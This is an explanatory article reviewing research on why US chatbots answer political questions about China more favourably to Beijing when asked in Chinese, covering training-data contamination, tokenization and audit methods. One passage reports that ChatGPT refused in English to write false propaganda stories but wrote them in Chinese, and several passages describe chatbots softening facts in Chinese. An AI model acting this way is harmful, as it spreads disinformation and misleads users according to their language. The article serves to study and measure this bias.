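# Western chatbots and Chinese state narratives when the question is asked in Chinese

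## How a chatbot's answer can depend on the language of the question

Chatbots from US and European companies tend to answer political questions about China more favourably to Beijing when the user writes in Chinese than in English. These chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models (LLMs). A language shift is a change in a model's stance when only the language of the question changes.

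Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten short questions about Taiwan in English and Chinese, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?". An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided a list of Chinese Communist Party phrases and evasions. Claude Opus 4.5 passed on all ten questions in English and on eight in Chinese. When Western models failed, their Chinese answers included the People's Republic's viewpoint more often than their English ones did. These results are thin evidence by themselves, because chance could easily produce a gap of two questions in ten (p = 0.157) and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed the opposite pattern. Ko is also a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the pass criteria assume a position that Beijing rejects. Larger tests with tighter controls show the shift much more clearly.

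### Where a model gets its text

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. It picks up whatever helps with the prediction, including grammar, facts, and which opinions usually follow which words. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example answers and ratings to turn it into an assistant, or chat model.

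A chatbot could learn to answer differently depending on the language of the question during either pretraining or post-training. If Chinese documents describe China differently from English ones, the model would learn two ways of writing about Xi Jinping just by learning to predict text. Post-training could have a similar effect if the examples and ratings favor replies that suit the kind of person likely to ask in that language.

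Much of the pretraining text comes from web crawls, which are automated copies of public web pages. One of the largest is Common Crawl, which by February 2024 held text from more than 250 billion pages collected over 17 years (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *State media control influences large language models*, *Nature*, 2026). The foundation behind Common Crawl tries to make each monthly crawl representative of the web, so a state newspaper can be included on the same terms as any other site. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt searched the collection for 326 domains that follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found material from 325 of them (*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*). This does not show how much of the Chinese text comes from the state.

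It also doesn't show what the companies kept. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the training data of the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested. They say only that they used publicly available data. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Common Crawl, so it probably trained its later models on it too.

### Why the two languages stay partly separate

Before a model processes a question, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. For each number, the model looks up a vector, a long row of values learned in training. The English word "Taiwan" and the Chinese word 台湾 get different numbers, so their vectors start out unrelated, and the model has to learn from how the words are used that they name the same island.

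Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how badly this can go. They invented 2,048 facts, for instance about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixed paraphrases of them into the pretraining text of bilingual models. Each fact appeared a set number of times in each language, from 0 to 1,000. Multiple-choice questions then tested what the models had learned, and the team fitted this equation:

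accuracy in language A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

The ratio 100 × β_B / β_A measures how much reading a fact once in language B is worth, as a percentage of reading it once in language A. It would be 100% if language made no difference. It was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian, and a larger model with 7 billion parameters reached only 5.9%.

To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues removed every difference between the languages except the tokens. They trained a model on two copies of English and gave the second copy its own set of token numbers. The score was −2.6%, effectively zero. When they forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of its vector, the score rose to 82.7%. Separate tokens are therefore enough to stop knowledge from passing between the two copies. However, the experiment did not include Chinese, and its models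 were small compared with commercial ones.

Commercial models transfer much more of their knowledge between languages. In *ECLeKTic* (2025), a test of this transfer, every closed commercial model could recall more than 60% of the facts it knew in the source language when asked in another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports an English-to-Persian transfer score of 39.9% for a model whose training text the researchers controlled. The two scores come from different tests, but both show partial transfer.

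Contested political claims may transfer between languages less easily than plain facts. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) attributes the separation between languages in a model to how informative the language of a text is and how easily the model can detect it. Chinese script is very easy to detect. It is also informative, because Chinese and English documents often disagree about the Communist Party, so using the language as a cue helps a model predict the next sentence. Applying the finding to politics is an inference, since the experiment tested factual knowledge in a controlled setting.

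The division is less sharp deeper inside the model, which processes text in layers, one after another. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They found that the early and late layers relied mostly on features specific to one language, while the middle layers used features that all five shared. Changing a small set of features in the last layers could replace one output language with another. So some of a model's weights, the values that training adjusts, serve particular languages, and others serve all of them.

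The shared middle layers often lean towards English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, decoded the intermediate layers of four open models as they generated text. In Mandarin output, between 41% and 71% of the words, depending on the model, passed through an English equivalent first. Nouns and verbs did so most often. *LinguaMap* (2026) lists several other studies with similar findings. Shared middle layers do not require English, though. They also appeared in a model that Harrasse and colleagues trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites work that found language-independent concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

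Using English as an internal intermediate probably makes a model's Chinese answers somewhat more like its English ones. But Schut and colleagues found that the internal vectors keep a component specific to the language, so the model can use the same concept of, say, the National People's Congress in both languages and still continue the sentence differently in Chinese.

### How the Chinese state shapes Chinese text

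The state affects what a crawler finds in Chinese in two ways: by removing text and by supplying it.

*Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China* (Green, Sprott and colleagues, 2024), a study for a commission that advises the US Congress, lists four bodies that share responsibility for removing content. These are the Party's Central Propaganda Department (or Publicity Department), the Cyberspace Administration, and the ministries for public security and for industry and information technology. Companies do most of the day-to-day deletion on their own platforms, because the law makes internet providers and website owners liable for what they carry. Control is not total, and Green and colleagues do not think the Party wants it to be. Censors often tolerate limited complaints about local corruption, but they enforce the rules strictly on criticism of senior leaders or the one-party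 system, and on the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Ahmed and colleagues use the term "censorship bias" for a model's tilt towards permitted views that comes from training on the text left after censorship.

Under current Party guidance, officials should treat deletion as a last resort and concentrate on "spreading positive propaganda", although local officials often delete anyway. The central government also writes articles and directs newspapers to run them. Waight and colleagues worked with 530,694 of these scripted articles from party and commercial papers. They use the term "state-coordinated media" for both these and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought through approved content. This material spreads more easily because state outlets often leave their articles free to read, while many independent publishers charge for access, and *The New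 York Times* has sued to stop AI companies from using its work without payment.

Removing text should leave gaps in a model, while supplying it should leave official phrases and praise. Either can happen without anyone in Beijing thinking about chatbots. The *Nature* team writes in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that it has no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence model output, though it expects such attempts in future.

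Chatbots offered in China also face direct rules. Regulations from 2023 require models to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and to avoid challenging state authority, and Zhang (2025) describes compliance as non-negotiable for developers. Ahmed and colleagues add that a model must pass official testing before it can legally reach users in mainland China. Most Western chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, have no such clearance, and the national firewall blocks them. The rules can explain the behaviour of a Chinese model such as DeepSeek Chat, which passed on only one of Ko's ten questions in either language, but they do not directly explain why a US model changes its answer when the user switches to Chinese.

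### Four kinds of echo and how to measure them

A chatbot can echo Beijing by repeating a false claim. It can also avoid false claims but soften or omit facts, describe the government more favourably, or refuse to answer. A model may do one of these without the others, and a test designed for one can miss the rest.

False claims are the easiest to count. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin on ten provably false claims from Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. This method works only for claims that can be proved false, so it leaves out questions such as whether China is a democracy.

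Omissions are harder to measure because the researcher needs a standard for what a full answer would contain. Ahmed and colleagues instead trained a classifier to tell text that had been through Chinese censorship from text that had not. The classifier was right 91% of the time, and they used it to rate the chatbots' answers.

Refusals are easy to count, but interpreting them requires a careful comparison. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The Board asked ten models for the same kinds of political criticism of governments in five countries with restrictive speech laws and five freer ones. Because the test compared countries, it bears on whether models defer to foreign speech laws but doesn't show whether their answers change with the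 language of the question.

Researchers usually measure tone by comparing answers in a paired-prompt audit, because tone has no natural unit. Waight and colleagues wrote 828 questions about leaders, institutions and political systems in six countries and put each one to a model in English and in Chinese. The language of an answer would show a judge which prompt produced it, so the team translated each answer into the other language. This gave two pairs per question, one entirely in English and one entirely in Chinese. The judge then chose the answer in each pair that reflected more positively on the country. The favourability rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the Chinese-prompted answer, and 50% means no difference.

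Translated prose can sound stiff, so translation does not fully hide an answer's original language. But the Chinese-prompted answer is translated in the English pair and original in the Chinese pair, so a simple preference for untranslated text should roughly cancel out. Questions about other countries serve as a control, because if Chinese-prompted answers were just warmer about everything, the effect would show up there too.

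Nine research assistants judged the answers in one part of the study. Because human rating is slow, the team used an LLM judge, a language model that rates other models' answers, for most of the work. GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged Anthropic's. As Ko also notes, a judge may favour answers from its own model family. This risk is smaller in a paired-prompt audit than in a ranking of companies, because both answers come from the same model, but the judge could still miss the same problems that model misses. Waight and colleagues checked a sample against the majority vote of three human raters and corrected their estimates for the judge's errors, which changed the results very little. *Model Audit*, their rerun on newer models, used a panel of six LLM judges from several companies and presented the answers in random order.

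The favourability rate records how often the answer in one language is more favourable, but not by how much, so many tiny differences would score as high as many large ones. Refusals can also distort the rate. A refusal is usually rated less favourable than a real answer, so a model that refused only in English would seem to favour Beijing in Chinese. In the rerun, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in at least one language, and the team dropped those questions to avoid this distortion. The rate also doesn't measure how pro-China a model is overall. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 59% on China because its English answers already praised the Chinese system, but in a direct comparison between models it was the most pro-China in both languages.

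## The American Security Project's test of five chatbots

In June 2025 the American Security Project, a US think tank, questioned five popular chatbots about China in English and simplified Chinese, and its report drew wide press coverage. Two tests from 2023 had already found that the answers of GPT-3.5, then ChatGPT's default model, differed between languages in a similar way.

### Two early tests of GPT-3.5

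In *Red AI?*, Zhou and Zhang (2023) put 533 political questions to GPT-3.5 in English and Chinese. They drew the topics mainly from the yearly reports in which the US and Chinese governments criticise each other's human rights records, so about half the questions concerned problems in China and half problems in the US. They also asked 184 natural science questions to see how often the English and Chinese answers disagreed on non-political topics.

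The English and Chinese answers agreed in content on 85.3% of the science questions but on only 72.6% of the questions about China. Answers about the US were about as consistent as those about science. In 58 of the 73 pairs that disagreed on China, the Chinese answer gave a more favorable picture of the country. In more than half of the 73, the two answers contradicted each other on facts. For example, Zhou and Zhang asked whether children with a rural household registration can attend urban public schools. The Chinese answer was that they have the same right to education as urban children, while the English answer was that the registration system shuts them out.

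Zhou and Zhang also measured tone. They trained a classifier on hand-labelled answers to score each reply as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). The average scores were:

| Language of the question | Questions about the US | Questions about China |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.33 | −0.56 |
| Simplified Chinese | −0.32 | −0.16 |

The Chinese and English answers differed only on China. Zhou and Zhang suspect that Chinese censorship made the Chinese answers milder and that Western writing about a "China threat" made the English ones harsher. GPT-4 showed the same pattern. The researchers could see which language each answer was in when they compared them by hand, but classifiers working on translated text supported their main conclusions.

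The second test looked at whether ChatGPT would write propaganda on request. *ChatGPT-3.5 Generates More Disinformation in Chinese than in English* (Wang, 2023) reports that NewsGuard asked it for news articles promoting seven false stories about China. In English, ChatGPT refused six of the seven, even after several attempts with leading questions. It wrote all seven in both simplified and traditional Chinese. One article in traditional characters claimed that the US military had brought the coronavirus to Wuhan. It quoted a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, but NewsGuard could find no record of the statement.

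Because these prompts asked for falsehoods, the test mainly measured whether ChatGPT's refusals worked as well in Chinese as in English. It is weaker evidence of how the chatbot would answer an ordinary question. NewsGuard repeated the test in January 2024 and got the same false narratives, according to Guess's *Media Watchdog finds ChatGPT Spreads More Disinformation in Chinese*. In its 2026 audit, which included ordinary questions, NewsGuard found a much smaller gap between the languages.

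### What the five chatbots answered

The American Security Project works on US national security. It published its test on 25 June 2025 as part of AI Imperative 2030, a campaign which argues that the "open world", led by the US, must win the AI race (American Security Project's *Sentinel Brief* (2025)). In other publications, the organisation warns that the Communist Party supports DeepSeek and that the US could lose the electric vehicle market to China. The finding therefore suits the campaign. That makes the choice of prompts and the scoring more important, but it doesn't make the finding wrong.

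The project tested OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and one Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. It did not test Claude. The individual answers below come from a press account, AI News' *Major AI chatbots parrot CCP propaganda* (2025), which quotes the Chinese-language answers in English translation.

When asked in English about the origin of Covid-19, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave the most widely accepted theory, that the virus passed from animals to people at a live animal market in Wuhan, and also mentioned a possible laboratory leak. Copilot and DeepSeek mentioned neither and called the evidence inconclusive. In Chinese, all five described the origin as an "unsolved mystery" or a "natural spillover event". Neither phrase is false, and natural spillover is the theory three of the chatbots gave in English. Gemini's Chinese answer showed the clearest sign of Beijing's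 influence. It added that people in the US and France had tested positive before anyone in Wuhan, implying that the virus came from outside China.

**Hong Kong.** In English, most of the US models replied that civil rights in Hong Kong had declined. Gemini wrote that political and civil liberties had been "severely curtailed". In Chinese, the chatbots presented violations of those liberties as the opinion of "some" people, and Gemini turned to Hong Kong's high rankings for economic freedom. Copilot offered travel tips. It may simply have misread the Chinese word for freedom, 自由, which is also part of 自由行, a common term for independent travel.

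Asked in English what happened on 4 June 1989, every model except DeepSeek named the Tiananmen Square Massacre. In Chinese, only ChatGPT used the word "massacre", while Copilot and DeepSeek wrote "the June 4th Incident". This term is weak evidence of Beijing's influence, although AI News describes it as aligned with the Party's framing, because 六四事件 ("June Fourth Incident") is also an everyday name for the event in Taiwan and Hong Kong, including among people who condemn the killings. Chinese officials more often speak of "political turmoil". Copilot's Chinese answer also said that the protesters wanted political reform and action against corruption, and that the government decided to use force to clear the area. Censors in China would remove these facts.

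On the Uyghurs, the Chinese answers followed the official position more closely. When asked whether the Party oppresses the Uyghurs, Copilot replied in Chinese that the international community holds different views. Copilot and DeepSeek described China's actions in Xinjiang as a matter of security and social stability and directed users to Chinese state websites. The government gives much the same justification for its detention centres, which it calls vocational training centres.

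**Territorial claims.** AI News mentions significant differences between the languages on this topic but quotes no answers. Zhou and Zhang found a similar difference in an earlier test, when they asked GPT-3.5 whether the South China Sea dispute shows "Chinese hegemonism". The English answer criticised China's military deployment as a step towards hegemony, while the Chinese answer gave both positive and negative views and called the matter complex.

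The project singled out Copilot as more likely than the other US models to present the Party's claims as authoritative, or as equal to accurate information. Grok was generally the most critical of Chinese state narratives. It was the only model whose English answer said that the military had killed unarmed civilians in 1989. But Grok, too, dropped the word "massacre" in Chinese.

### How far the test can be trusted

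The project's web summary and the AI News account both leave out how many prompts the testers used, how many times they repeated each one, and what rules they used to judge the answers. Repeats matter because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Copilot's travel tips, for instance, might not have appeared on a second attempt. Zhou and Zhang reduced this problem by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero.

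Neither account mentions whether the testers were blinded to the language of the prompts. If they knew which answers came from Chinese prompts, they may have read an ambiguous phrase such as "different views" as propaganda in Chinese and as ordinary caution in English. The press account also doesn't describe any control questions about other governments, so the chatbots may just be vaguer in Chinese on every sensitive subject. Zhou and Zhang included such questions, and GPT-3.5's answers about the US were just as negative in Chinese as in English, which counts against that explanation for that model.

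The scoring also appears strict. Most of the English answers on Tiananmen called the event a "crackdown" or "suppression" and did not name who killed whom. The project treated this softening as a problem too, although English-language newspapers also use "crackdown". If an English answer already falls short of the standard, only the further change in the Chinese answer counts as a language shift. Some press coverage blurred this distinction. Politico, as quoted in the American Security Project's *ASP Report on CCP Propaganda in U.S. AI Responses* (2025), reported that several models left out the killing of civilians and wrote of an "incident" or "clash", but the quoted passage does not identify the language of those answers.

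The examples show that widely used chatbots gave different answers in the two languages in 2025, but they don't show how often this happened and are too few to rank the companies reliably. The much larger audit by Waight and colleagues found a shift in the same direction for both ChatGPT and Claude.

### The project's explanation

The project blames the models' training text. In its view, people working for the Party pose online as foreign citizens and organisations and write in many languages. State media then spread this material widely, and AI companies collect it along with the rest of the web. AI News describes no examination of training data in the report, so the project proposed this cause but did not test it.

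It also leaves the difference between the languages largely unexplained. Fake accounts that write in many languages should affect English answers as well as Chinese ones, so they could help explain the softened English wording. They don't explain why the same chatbot would write "massacre" in English and "incident" in Chinese. Censorship and official news inside China explain that more directly, because they mostly affect Chinese text.

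Some of the difference may come from web searches rather than training. A chatbot that searches for pages in Chinese will find more state media, which may be why Copilot and DeepSeek sent users to state websites. In its 2026 audit, NewsGuard attributes the gap between Mandarin and English to differences in the information sources and systems the chatbots rely on. The American Security Project's examples do not separate what a model learned in training from what it found online.

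Developers could also widen the gap between the English and Chinese answers when they correct their models. Manning, an author of the report, told The Register that companies will probably keep collecting text indiscriminately and adjusting their models afterwards, because this is easier than keeping propaganda out of the training data. If a company made most of those adjustments in English, its model's Chinese answers would stay closer to the original training text. The project's test provides no evidence on whether this happened.

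### Do Chinese rules affect Copilot abroad?

The project also suggests why Microsoft might differ from other US companies. According to AI News, the project notes that Microsoft runs five data centres in mainland China and must follow Chinese law to keep its access to the market. The project describes Microsoft's censorship tools as stricter than those of its Chinese competitors, and says they remove topics such as Tiananmen Square and democracy from Microsoft's services.

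There is good evidence that Microsoft censors its search engine, Bing, in China. *Missing Links* (2023), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, compared censorship on eight search platforms available in China. Bing had fewer censorship rules than its main competitor, Baidu, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more search results. When the study came out, Microsoft told Fox News that it had not yet fully analysed the findings.

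Bloomberg reported in 2024, citing people who had worked at Microsoft, that the company chose to filter more than it had to because it didn't want China to block Bing again. The government had blocked Bing soon after it launched there in June 2009, just before the 20th anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. Microsoft disputes this account and told Bloomberg that Bing is the least censored search engine in China, that the company removes results only in response to narrow legal orders, and that it regularly pushes back.

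Copilot differs because Microsoft does not offer it to the general public in mainland China. Microsoft lists mainland China as an exception to Copilot's worldwide availability, and an older Microsoft list also excluded China. Li (2024) reported in March 2024 that Bing Chat and Copilot were inaccessible in China, partly because of data rules. A Microsoft official said that business customers in "Greater China" were using Copilot, but that term usually includes Hong Kong and Taiwan. China's rules for public chatbots therefore give Microsoft no direct legal reason to change what Copilot tells a user in the US.

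Filtering designed for China could still reach other countries by accident, as it did with Bing in 2021. Shortly before the Tiananmen anniversary that year, image searches for "tank man", the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks, returned no results anywhere in the world. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had accidentally applied its Chinese filter globally. Microsoft blamed an "accidental human error".

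Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) found a longer-lasting problem in Bing's autosuggestions, the searches that Bing proposes while a user types. In December 2021 the researchers tested nearly 105,000 people's names from the English and Chinese Wikipedias. They counted a name as censored if Bing never suggested it, even though Bing's data showed at least 35 searches for it in the region over six months.

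With Bing set to the United States and English, 32 names in Chinese characters met this test. Of these, 30 were politically sensitive in China, compared with 11 of 120 randomly sampled uncensored names. Such a difference is very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 2.61 × 10⁻²⁰). Bing also censored eight names in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. All eight were politically sensitive, and one was Xi Jinping. In May 2022 the researchers tried every date in the year, and "june fourth" was the only one for which Bing's US version gave no suggestions.

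Citizen Lab found no explicit evidence that Microsoft had agreed to the censorship to please Beijing. The censored names changed over time, which suggests the censorship was an unintended effect of a complicated system. The researchers considered whether Bing was using searches by people in China, who can't easily look up dissidents, to generate suggestions for Americans. That might explain why dissidents' names were missing, but not why Xi Jinping's was, since people in China are free to search for it. They also considered whether Bing's developers, many of whom work in China, had treated such filtering as normal or failed to notice it. Whatever the cause, they argued that the censorship probably could not have spread abroad if Microsoft had never built it for China.

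Microsoft told Vice that it had fixed a "technical error" affecting a small number of users and could not reproduce the other examples. It added that a missing suggestion does not mean Bing has blocked it. Citizen Lab replied that it had seen no change in Bing's overall tendency to censor such terms abroad. Citizen Lab ran its test of dates the day after Microsoft responded to the researchers.

These findings make a leak into Copilot plausible, especially since Copilot began as Bing Chat, but they do not show that one happened. The Bing study found censorship under US settings in both Chinese characters and Latin letters, whereas Copilot's answers changed with the language of the question. Copilot's Chinese answer about 1989 also does not look censored by a Chinese filter. When a Bloomberg journalist searched for the Tiananmen Square massacre on Bing's Chinese version, the results mentioned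 neither the protests nor the violence, while Copilot's answer described both.

ChatGPT and Gemini also changed their answers in Chinese, even though Google had withdrawn its search engine from China in 2010, so Microsoft's obligations there could at most explain why Copilot's answers seemed closer to Beijing's position than those of the other US chatbots. Neither Microsoft's statements about Bing nor Citizen Lab's research shows a deliberate policy that affects Copilot outside China. A better test would put the same Chinese-language questions to Copilot and to the OpenAI model it runs on, with web search turned off for both. If only Copilot's answers favoured Beijing, the likely cause would be something Microsoft had added.

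## Chinese state media in the training data

The American Security Project blamed the chatbots' training text without examining any. In the first three of the six studies in their *Nature* paper, Waight and colleagues searched a public collection of web text for state-coordinated media, tested whether commercial models had memorised passages of it, and trained an open model on more of it to see whether its answers changed. Two of the team, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, had started on this problem five years earlier with two Chinese encyclopedias.

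### What software learned from two encyclopedias

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares the word associations that software learns from Baidu Baike and from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Baidu Baike had 16 million entries in 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, which the national firewall has blocked completely since May 2015. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publishing it and makes editors register under their real names. On sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders, editors may cite only government outlets. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", the site returned an error.

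The software was Word2Vec, a program much simpler than a chatbot. It gives each word a single vector, called a word embedding, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words that people use in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this: it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Yang and Roberts scored each political word t as follows:

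s(t) = average cosine with positive words − average cosine with negative words

The study used two lists of positive and negative words. The first contrasted words for stability and prosperity with words for chaos and decline, because Party propaganda associates China with the former and Western democracy with the latter. The second came from a general dictionary of approving and disapproving Chinese words. The effect sizes below are the difference between the two encyclopedias' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative number means Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia.

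| Topic | Stability versus chaos | Approving versus disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Protests and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of the differences match the Party's position, and embeddings from the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, mostly differed from Wikipedia's in the same directions. The 0.06 for freedom and the −0.09 for protests could easily be due to chance. The results for dissidents and activists contradict each other, probably because Baidu Baike contains too little about them. Yang and Roberts looked up 18 such people and found that Chinese Wikipedia had more pages linking to two thirds of them than Baidu Baike did, despite being much smaller. Censorship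 seems to have kept the software from learning much about these people, rather than teaching it to associate them with negative words.

To see whether the associations matter in practice, Yang and Roberts trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative. They used the same 2,600 or so hand-labelled headlines each time and changed only the embeddings. On new headlines containing political words, the best program was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. But the errors differed. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, the programs tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. One of them gave a negative label to a headline about Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The Wikipedia version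 and the human labeller called it positive. Headlines about surveillance showed no clear difference.

Both encyclopedias are in Chinese, so language cannot explain these results. But Yang and Roberts could not separate censorship from other differences between the two sites. The firewall keeps most people in mainland China off Wikipedia, so the two groups of editors may hold different views. Censorship also affects who volunteers as an editor and what they know, so it is hard to say what an uncensored Baidu Baike would look like.

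### State wording in a public web collection

In Study 1, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX for wording they could trace to the Chinese state. CulturaX is an open collection of cleaned and de-duplicated text derived from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part contains 189.5 million documents, each from a web page.

The team compared these documents with two collections of state-coordinated media: the 530,694 scripted newspaper articles, published between 2012 and 2022, and 198,872 articles from the Xuexi Qiangguo app. About 622,000 articles remained after the team removed duplicates. A program split every text into overlapping sequences of five words and measured how many sequences two texts had in common. If each sequence occurs only once in a text, the formula is:

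similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in text A × sequences in text B)

Suppose a scripted article has 100 distinct sequences, a web page has 400, and they share 50. The similarity is 50 divided by the square root of 100 × 400, which is 50/200 = 0.25. The team counted a similarity of 0.2 or higher as a match, so this page would match.

In this example the page contains half of the article, but the shared wording makes up only an eighth of the page, so a match does not mean that the whole page is state text. The measure can also miss copies, because a page more than 25 times as long as an article could include the entire article and still score below 0.2.

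Two research assistants checked the cut-off by reading pairs of documents and judging whether one had copied from the other or both had copied from a shared source. For pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Both found copying more often at higher scores. So some matches near the cut-off are probably false, but most are real. Few were complete reprints, and many of the matched pages combined several unrelated items.

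In the Chinese part of CulturaX, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. The share was much higher in documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. It was highest for plenums, the full meetings of the Party's Central Committee. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. A model trained on this collection would therefore be exposed to state wording fairly rarely in general, but often in Chinese text about the Party.

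The team's best-known comparison is with Wikipedia, a standard source of training text. The matched documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's web addresses by about 41 to 1. But this comparison counts copies of state text anywhere on the web while leaving out the many copies of Wikipedia on other sites. In a fairer test, the team applied the same five-word matching to 745,640 Wikipedia articles. These matched 0.13% of the collection, which reduces the ratio to about 12 to 1. The gap is still large, given that the two sets of source texts were of similar size.

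Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in the collection. The team's list of sites was incomplete, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. The ten sites with the most matches included the Xinhua news agency and the central government's own website, but also a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. In *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* (Clark and Kiderra), study co-author Stewart describes how the material recirculates through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary pages. Developers who blocked official websites would therefore remove only a small part of it.

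It also makes the origin of each match less certain. Waight and colleagues think that some matches come from newspapers that had to print the scripts, but that more come from standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet. Officials and companies often repeat such phrases without receiving a script, and news outlets outside China also quote scripted articles. So the 1.64% measures how far state wording has spread, not how many pages the government ordered someone to publish.

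The figure probably understates the state's total influence on the collection, because the two sets of articles cover only part of what the state writes or controls. When the team matched a sample of CulturaX against 7.2 million Xinhua articles and almost 90,000 transcripts of the main evening television news, the match rates were higher and again rose for political keywords. The method also cannot detect what censors deleted.

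CulturaX is not the training set of ChatGPT or Claude. Developers filter web text in ways they do not disclose, and their filters could remove much of the state media text or keep it because official prose is usually grammatical and carefully edited. The rate of matches also varies within CulturaX, which combines five versions of the crawl. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a companion page by the team, reports a rate of 2.1% in mC4, the version with the most matches.

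### What commercial models had memorised

Study 2 tested the commercial models themselves. Language models can reproduce a small part of their training text nearly word for word, and they do so more often when the model is larger or the text appeared more times. If a model can complete a distinctive passage, that passage was therefore probably in its training data.

Waight and colleagues used lasso regression to pick the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text. For comparison, they picked 1,000 phrases typical of CulturaX documents that had little or no overlap with state media. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending.

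The comparison used edit distance, the number of characters one must add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a score from 0, for an exact copy, to 1. The team counted a phrase as memorised if the score was below 0.4. If both endings were 20 characters long, the phrase would count as memorised with at most seven changes (0.35).

The five models (GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet) completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. The team excluded cases where a model refused to answer.

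A threshold of 0.4 is generous, since more than a third of the characters can be wrong. With a stricter threshold of 0.2, the models still completed about half as many state phrases as at 0.4. With thirty-word phrases, most models still completed more state phrases than ordinary ones. The exception was GPT-3.5 Instruct, which completed slightly fewer.

A more serious objection is that official Chinese is full of slogans. One of the memorised phrases lists the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds", which are standard formulas of loyalty to the Party and to Xi. If such a phrase can end in only one way, a model might complete it without having seen any particular state article. The team tested this by searching 9.5 million CulturaX documents for every phrase opening and recording how each one continued. It then calculated the entropy of the endings:

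H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of cases with ending x. Entropy is 0 if an opening always continues the same way, and it rises as the endings become more varied. It was 0 for 44% of the ordinary openings but only 6.5% of the state ones. By this measure the state phrases were harder to guess, so the slogans' predictability does not explain the result. A weakness of the check is that it counted two endings as different even if they differed by a single word.

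In the same search, the typical ordinary opening appeared 3,469 times in the sample and the typical state opening only 89 times. Many of the ordinary phrases were notices, such as a website's statement that it does not endorse an article it has reposted. Models usually memorise frequent text better, yet they completed the rarer state phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones. The companies' filters may have removed more of the repeated notices than of the official prose, which would make state text more common in commercial training data than in CulturaX. The study did not test this explanation, and others are possible.

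A model that reproduces a slogan exactly has not necessarily trained on whole state articles. The team therefore took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half of each passage to complete. The models produced 50 successful completions, covering 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of them, GPT-3.5 Instruct ten, GPT-4o nine, GPT-4 four and Claude 3 Sonnet one.

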